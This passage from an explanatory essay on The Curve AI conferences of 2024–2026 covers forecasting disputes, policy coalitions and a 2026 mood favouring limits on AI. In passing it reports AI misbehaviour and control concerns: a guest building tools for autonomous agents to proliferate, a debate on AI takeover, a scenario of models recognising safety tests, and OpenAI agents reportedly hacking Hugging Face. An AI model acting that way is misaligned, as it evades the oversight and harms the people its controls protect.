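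That is a real weakness in systems that can prove famous theorems, and it is the floor that Newton told skeptics to stop focusing on. It is weaker support for Marcus's theory of memorised examples, because most of the drop could come from occasional slips rather than special trouble with new wording. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Occasional slips are still a problem for someone who wants to leave a machine unsupervised.

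The argument about money is still open. People will pay for the products. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. But Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argued in November that competition and the cost of training had kept profits out of reach, as he had warned in 2023. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man?*, announced that the bubble seemed to have popped, as AI shares fell after Jensen Huang left as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang was back within about a week, after President Trump intervened. A fall in share prices might show that investors paid too much, but not that the technology had stopped improving.

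The skeptics who expected slow change in the wider economy also have some support. Todd, who expected the same, found no large effects on economic output or employment so far. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a view that Newton's division leaves out. They treat AI as a normal technology but insist that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

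Newton and Marcus had agreed all along that AI was already doing harm. Newton's essay cited Amazon's security chief, who said that attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, October 2026) lists a new wave of hacking among the harms, alongside phishing, disinformation and deepfake pornography.

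## How did the later conferences differ?

In spring 2025, Steve Newman announced in Second Thoughts that The Curve would become an annual event backed by a new think tank, the Golden Gate Institute for AI. He had founded the institute with Rachel Weinberg and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who had run an investment fund for social causes and a consulting practice that advised nonprofits on AI.

### Why Newman wanted an institute

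Newman complained that nobody could make sense of what experts wrote about AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, had just projected superintelligence in as little as three years. At about the same time, a podcast with two Epoch AI researchers came out, titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman had worked in technology for 40 years and spent much of every day following AI, yet he couldn't tell how the two forecasts related. He argued that decision-makers can't work out what to do when experts are "talking past one another". He blamed the confusion for needless fights and for the failure to adopt even basic transparency measures.

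Newman thought the 2024 conference had shown that the remedy was to get people from separate circles talking in the right setting. His evidence was the guests' praise and Nathan Young's list of changed views. That suggests guests learned from one another, but he was promising that their conversations would also help people who weren't there. The institute would therefore prepare its discussions, steer them towards a goal and publish the results where it could. One early product was a post about things people do that AI was still bad at.

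The Golden Gate Institute for AI lists its four topics under headings that don't mention catastrophe: the speed of AI development, its economic impact, democracy and governance, and realising AI's benefits.

### The three editions compared

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 22–24 November | 3–5 October | 2–4 October |
| Host | Weinberg and the Manifund team | Golden Gate Institute for AI and Manifund | Golden Gate Institute for AI |
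| Guests | 220 (150 planned) | About 350 (250 planned) | A few hundred |
| Admission | Mostly by invitation, but anyone could apply | By invitation or application | "Invitation only", but with application deadlines |
| Stated purpose | Bring together people shaping "the trajectory of transformative AI" | Find "the best outcomes from advanced AI" | Find "the best outcomes from transformative AI" |

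Admission changed less than the term "invitation-only" suggests. The organisers use it in Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, the announcement for 2026, but they also give three application deadlines and urge readers to nudge their friends to apply. Journalists apply like everyone else and wear a press badge. An individual ticket cost between $450 and $1,200, depending on how early the guest bought it, with discounts for people who couldn't afford one.

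The range of guests grew in 2025 to include a congressman, union leaders and Hollywood actors. For 2026 the organisers explicitly promised "accelerationists and safety advocates", which they had not done in their first pitch to sponsors. The announced speakers included Matt Perault, who runs AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; the president of the service workers' union SEIU; and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists in the safety camp. Neither Marcus nor Sayash Kapoor was on that list, though the organisers said many more names would follow.

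The format stayed close to the original. The organisers told guests to skip sessions if they were having a good conversation, and gave them a roster to help them find people. They also held a track of talks under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Other sessions are on YouTube, including *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*, a talk by Josh Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment in 2025, about how AI might upset markets, institutions and people's sense of purpose.

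### A condition of entry

In its 2025 announcement, the Golden Gate Institute for AI said all the guests would "expect AI to be a transformative technology", work to shape its course, excel at what they do and argue constructively. The organisers repeated the first condition for 2026.

Taken literally, it excludes skeptics who think AI is a passing craze. Other skeptics could still qualify, because "transformative" doesn't imply a particular date or method. Marcus would qualify because he expects artificial general intelligence eventually, and Kapoor would because he compares AI with electricity and the internet. Kapoor and the journalist Timothy Lee both spoke in 2025.

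The condition makes practical sense, because people can't get far in planning for AI's effects while still arguing about whether there will be any. But it also makes agreement among the guests weak evidence that they are right. Mowshowitz described a board in 2025 on which guests rated how important AI would be. Most of the dozens of pins put it on a level with the rise of the human species, and only one put it as low as electricity and the internet. The person who set up the board then explained that even this pin was an example, placed there because they had wrongly expected some guests to rate AI that low, so Kapoor evidently didn't use the board.

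### Different conferences in the same weekend

Mowshowitz had found the first year's meeting of opposing camps tamer than billed. In *Bending the Curve*, he borrowed a phrase from Nathan Lambert to describe the second conference as a meeting of Washington and San Francisco. Accelerationists and the worried mostly got along, he wrote, "because the rest of the world has gone blind and mad". He thought almost none of the policies that had a chance of passing forced a choice between the camps' aims. At one session, a speaker said that if America lost its lead in AI, it would probably be through failing to supply enough electricity, failing to attract talent or selling away its advantage in chips. Mowshowitz thought the government was on course to do all three, and complaints like these gave the two camps a common target for criticism.

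Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who champions open models, spent much of the weekend debating timelines. He found wide agreement that AI would soon automate AI research, but he disagreed. By Mowshowitz's account, Lambert expected AI to do most of research engineers' work within a few years, but thought people would still slow the process because real science is messy and social. Mowshowitz, by contrast, kept finding sessions on jobs, privacy or democracy whose speakers assumed, without saying so, that AI would improve little further. So many sessions ran at once that guests could spend the whole weekend among people who shared one set of assumptions, even if the guest list was varied.

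Lambert's case for open models depends partly on how fast he expects AI to progress. One reader of his newsletter, Interconnects, objected that the most capable closed models decide economic and military power, so open ones matter little to geopolitics. Many Curve guests would probably agree. Lambert answered that slower progress would give cheap, "good enough" models time to spread. He also said that many people abroad wouldn't use American web services, a point that doesn't depend on progress slowing. If progress stopped, he added, the leading labs might collapse under their own valuations and leave the field to Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. He thought this unlikely, and the past year has made it look even less likely.

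The most radical accelerationist in the 2025 accounts, a guest known online as Deepfates, went largely unchallenged. Deepfates told people about working for a rogue AI and building tools to help autonomous agents proliferate, and they responded with "polite confusion". Mowshowitz inferred that Deepfates would be content for AIs to take over. He had not met this sort of opponent at the 2024 conference and, as far as he knows, did not meet Deepfates in 2025. He conceded that some strong disagreements at the conference went undiscussed.

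Lee debated Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, on whether people will find it hard to keep AI agents under control. Mowshowitz was at another talk but had expected the debate to be very funny and one-sided, evidently in Shlegeris's favour. Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*, was more impressed by Lee. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Pariser reports Lee's argument that intelligence alone wouldn't let an AI take over the world, because the world is chaotic and other AIs, perhaps slightly less intelligent but vigilant, would be trying to stop it.

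### Unexpected allies

Pariser's piece circulated on its own before the organisers republished it in their newsletter. They also collected shorter comments in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*. They chose whom to ask and which words to put in bold, so the collection is naturally warm, but it also records where guests were surprised to agree. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that people on the left and the right shared her worry about how much a personal AI assistant will know about its user. Sabrina Ross of Meta noticed that people who fear AI and people who welcome it both want transparency, the first to catch danger early and the second to build trust.

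Jack Clark of Anthropic thought the strangest pairing, Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right, might form a coalition because both fear that AI could damage society badly enough to call for great care in deploying it. He cited the "horseshoe theory" of politics, in which the two extremes end up closer to each other than to the centre. He had in mind the part of the right represented by Joe Allen, an editor at Steve Bannon's *War Room* who opposes surveillance, transhumanism (using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind) and most AI. According to Pariser, Stinebrickner-Kauffman's interview with Allen was the most crowded session of the conference. Allen called The Curve "an incubator for ideological mutants" and admitted he enjoyed it.

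Such a coalition could agree on caution for now, but it would have more trouble agreeing on the purpose of that caution, because some safety researchers hope for a superintelligence that people can trust and Allen would object even to a trustworthy one.

### The grand bargain

In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, asked whether this goodwill could survive outside the venue. He wrote the essay for the organisers' newsletter, where they added that they were not endorsing his policy ideas. He thought AI politics was turning towards short clips from Senate hearings and whatever frightened voters before the midterms. He feared this would scatter the guests into larger coalitions that cared little about the details.

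Leicht's test case was a deal that many guests discussed in private. The safety camp would get federal safety rules for the most advanced models, and accelerationists would get federal preemption, a national law overriding the state AI laws they dislike. Leicht met few people at the conference who would have refused. But he saw deep distrust, much of it left over from SB 1047, and a temptation on each side to trick the other into a better deal. He thought people whose wider influence was shrinking took comfort in fights they could still win, even small ones against groups close to their own.

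A few weeks later he saw signs of both distrust and goodwill between the camps. A public call to prohibit superintelligence had confirmed some people's fears about the safety camp, and online attacks on Anthropic and on SB 53, a newer Californian AI law, had confirmed others' fears about the accelerationists. But White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had written a conciliatory post about his disagreements with the safety movement, and many safety advocates replied in the same spirit.

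The deal had not happened by the middle of 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Labenz introduces a discussion of what state governments had done "in the absence of preemption". The conference guests may have agreed as readily as Leicht believed, but few of them could pass legislation.

### What came of the conversations

The best candidate for a concrete result is a 2025 session in which Kapoor, who sees AI as a normal technology, and Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, discussed what they agreed about. According to Pariser, both thought that the size of coding tasks AI could complete alone might quadruple within a year, and that revenue might reach $60–70 billion in 2026. The revenue forecast looks too low beside Todd's count for OpenAI and Anthropic. They also agreed that there is a wide gap between progress in a lab and use in the world. They disagreed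 about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kapoor's side thinks that is a long way off, if it ever comes.

Authors from the two sides wrote a joint essay after the session, though the timing alone doesn't show that the session led to it. Leicht mentions a three-hour session with Kapoor, probably the same one, and notes that Krishnan asked for more conversations of exactly this kind. Krishnan was later announced as a speaker for 2026.

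Other results were smaller. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said she heard dozens of ideas about AI safety and student privacy that she hoped to use in training union members. Pariser decided during the weekend that researchers were concentrating too much on aligning individual models and not enough on how societies of AI agents behave. He admitted that he was applying his usual way of looking at things to a new field.

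Dean Ball's career has changed more than most guests'. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025 and was the main staff author of America's AI Action Plan. In 2026 he announced that he would build a Strategic Futures team at OpenAI. He told Labenz that the leading labs had become new centres of political and economic power, and that he couldn't think clearly about them from outside. There is no sign that The Curve led to either job. He still worries about governments monopolising advanced AI, but he is also intrigued by the idea that regulators could signal they wouldn't treat a narrow agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel.

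### October 2026

By the third edition, slowing down AI development had become a main subject. Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers wanted to consider limits on the intelligence of future systems. Strict limits would amount to a ban on superintelligence. The speakers gave few details, but Newton suggested that limits might restrict the use of advanced models for AI research, the computing power a system gets, or how many copies of itself it can run. He pointed out that nobody has the means to enforce such rules, that no single company or country could impose them, and that the American government opposes them.

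Newton considered the speakers' agreement newsworthy. He couldn't name them because they spoke under the Chatham House Rule, and he doesn't say how many there were or whether anyone argued against them. He also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Still, he had complained in 2024 that he heard nobody ask for faster development, and two years later he was most struck by talk of a ceiling.

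The other detailed account, which the organisers published, supports his description of the mood. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, found "fear and dread bordering on panic" beneath a cheerful surface. One panel opened with a scenario for 2027 in which AI agents first write most of the code, then run most of the experiments, and by the end of the year set the research agenda, while the models learn to recognise safety tests and human reviewers stop saying no. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this timeline. A friend at a major lab told him that every lab had a plan for controlling its systems for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable one after that. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, was among the guests with longer timelines, and she expected a basic form of superintelligence in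 perhaps five to ten years.

Both writers trace much of the alarm to events outside the conference, especially an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One lab leader said the incident had substantially increased his concern that the labs would lose control. More than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top labs had also signed a letter in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. This is a more modest request than asking for a slowdown itself.
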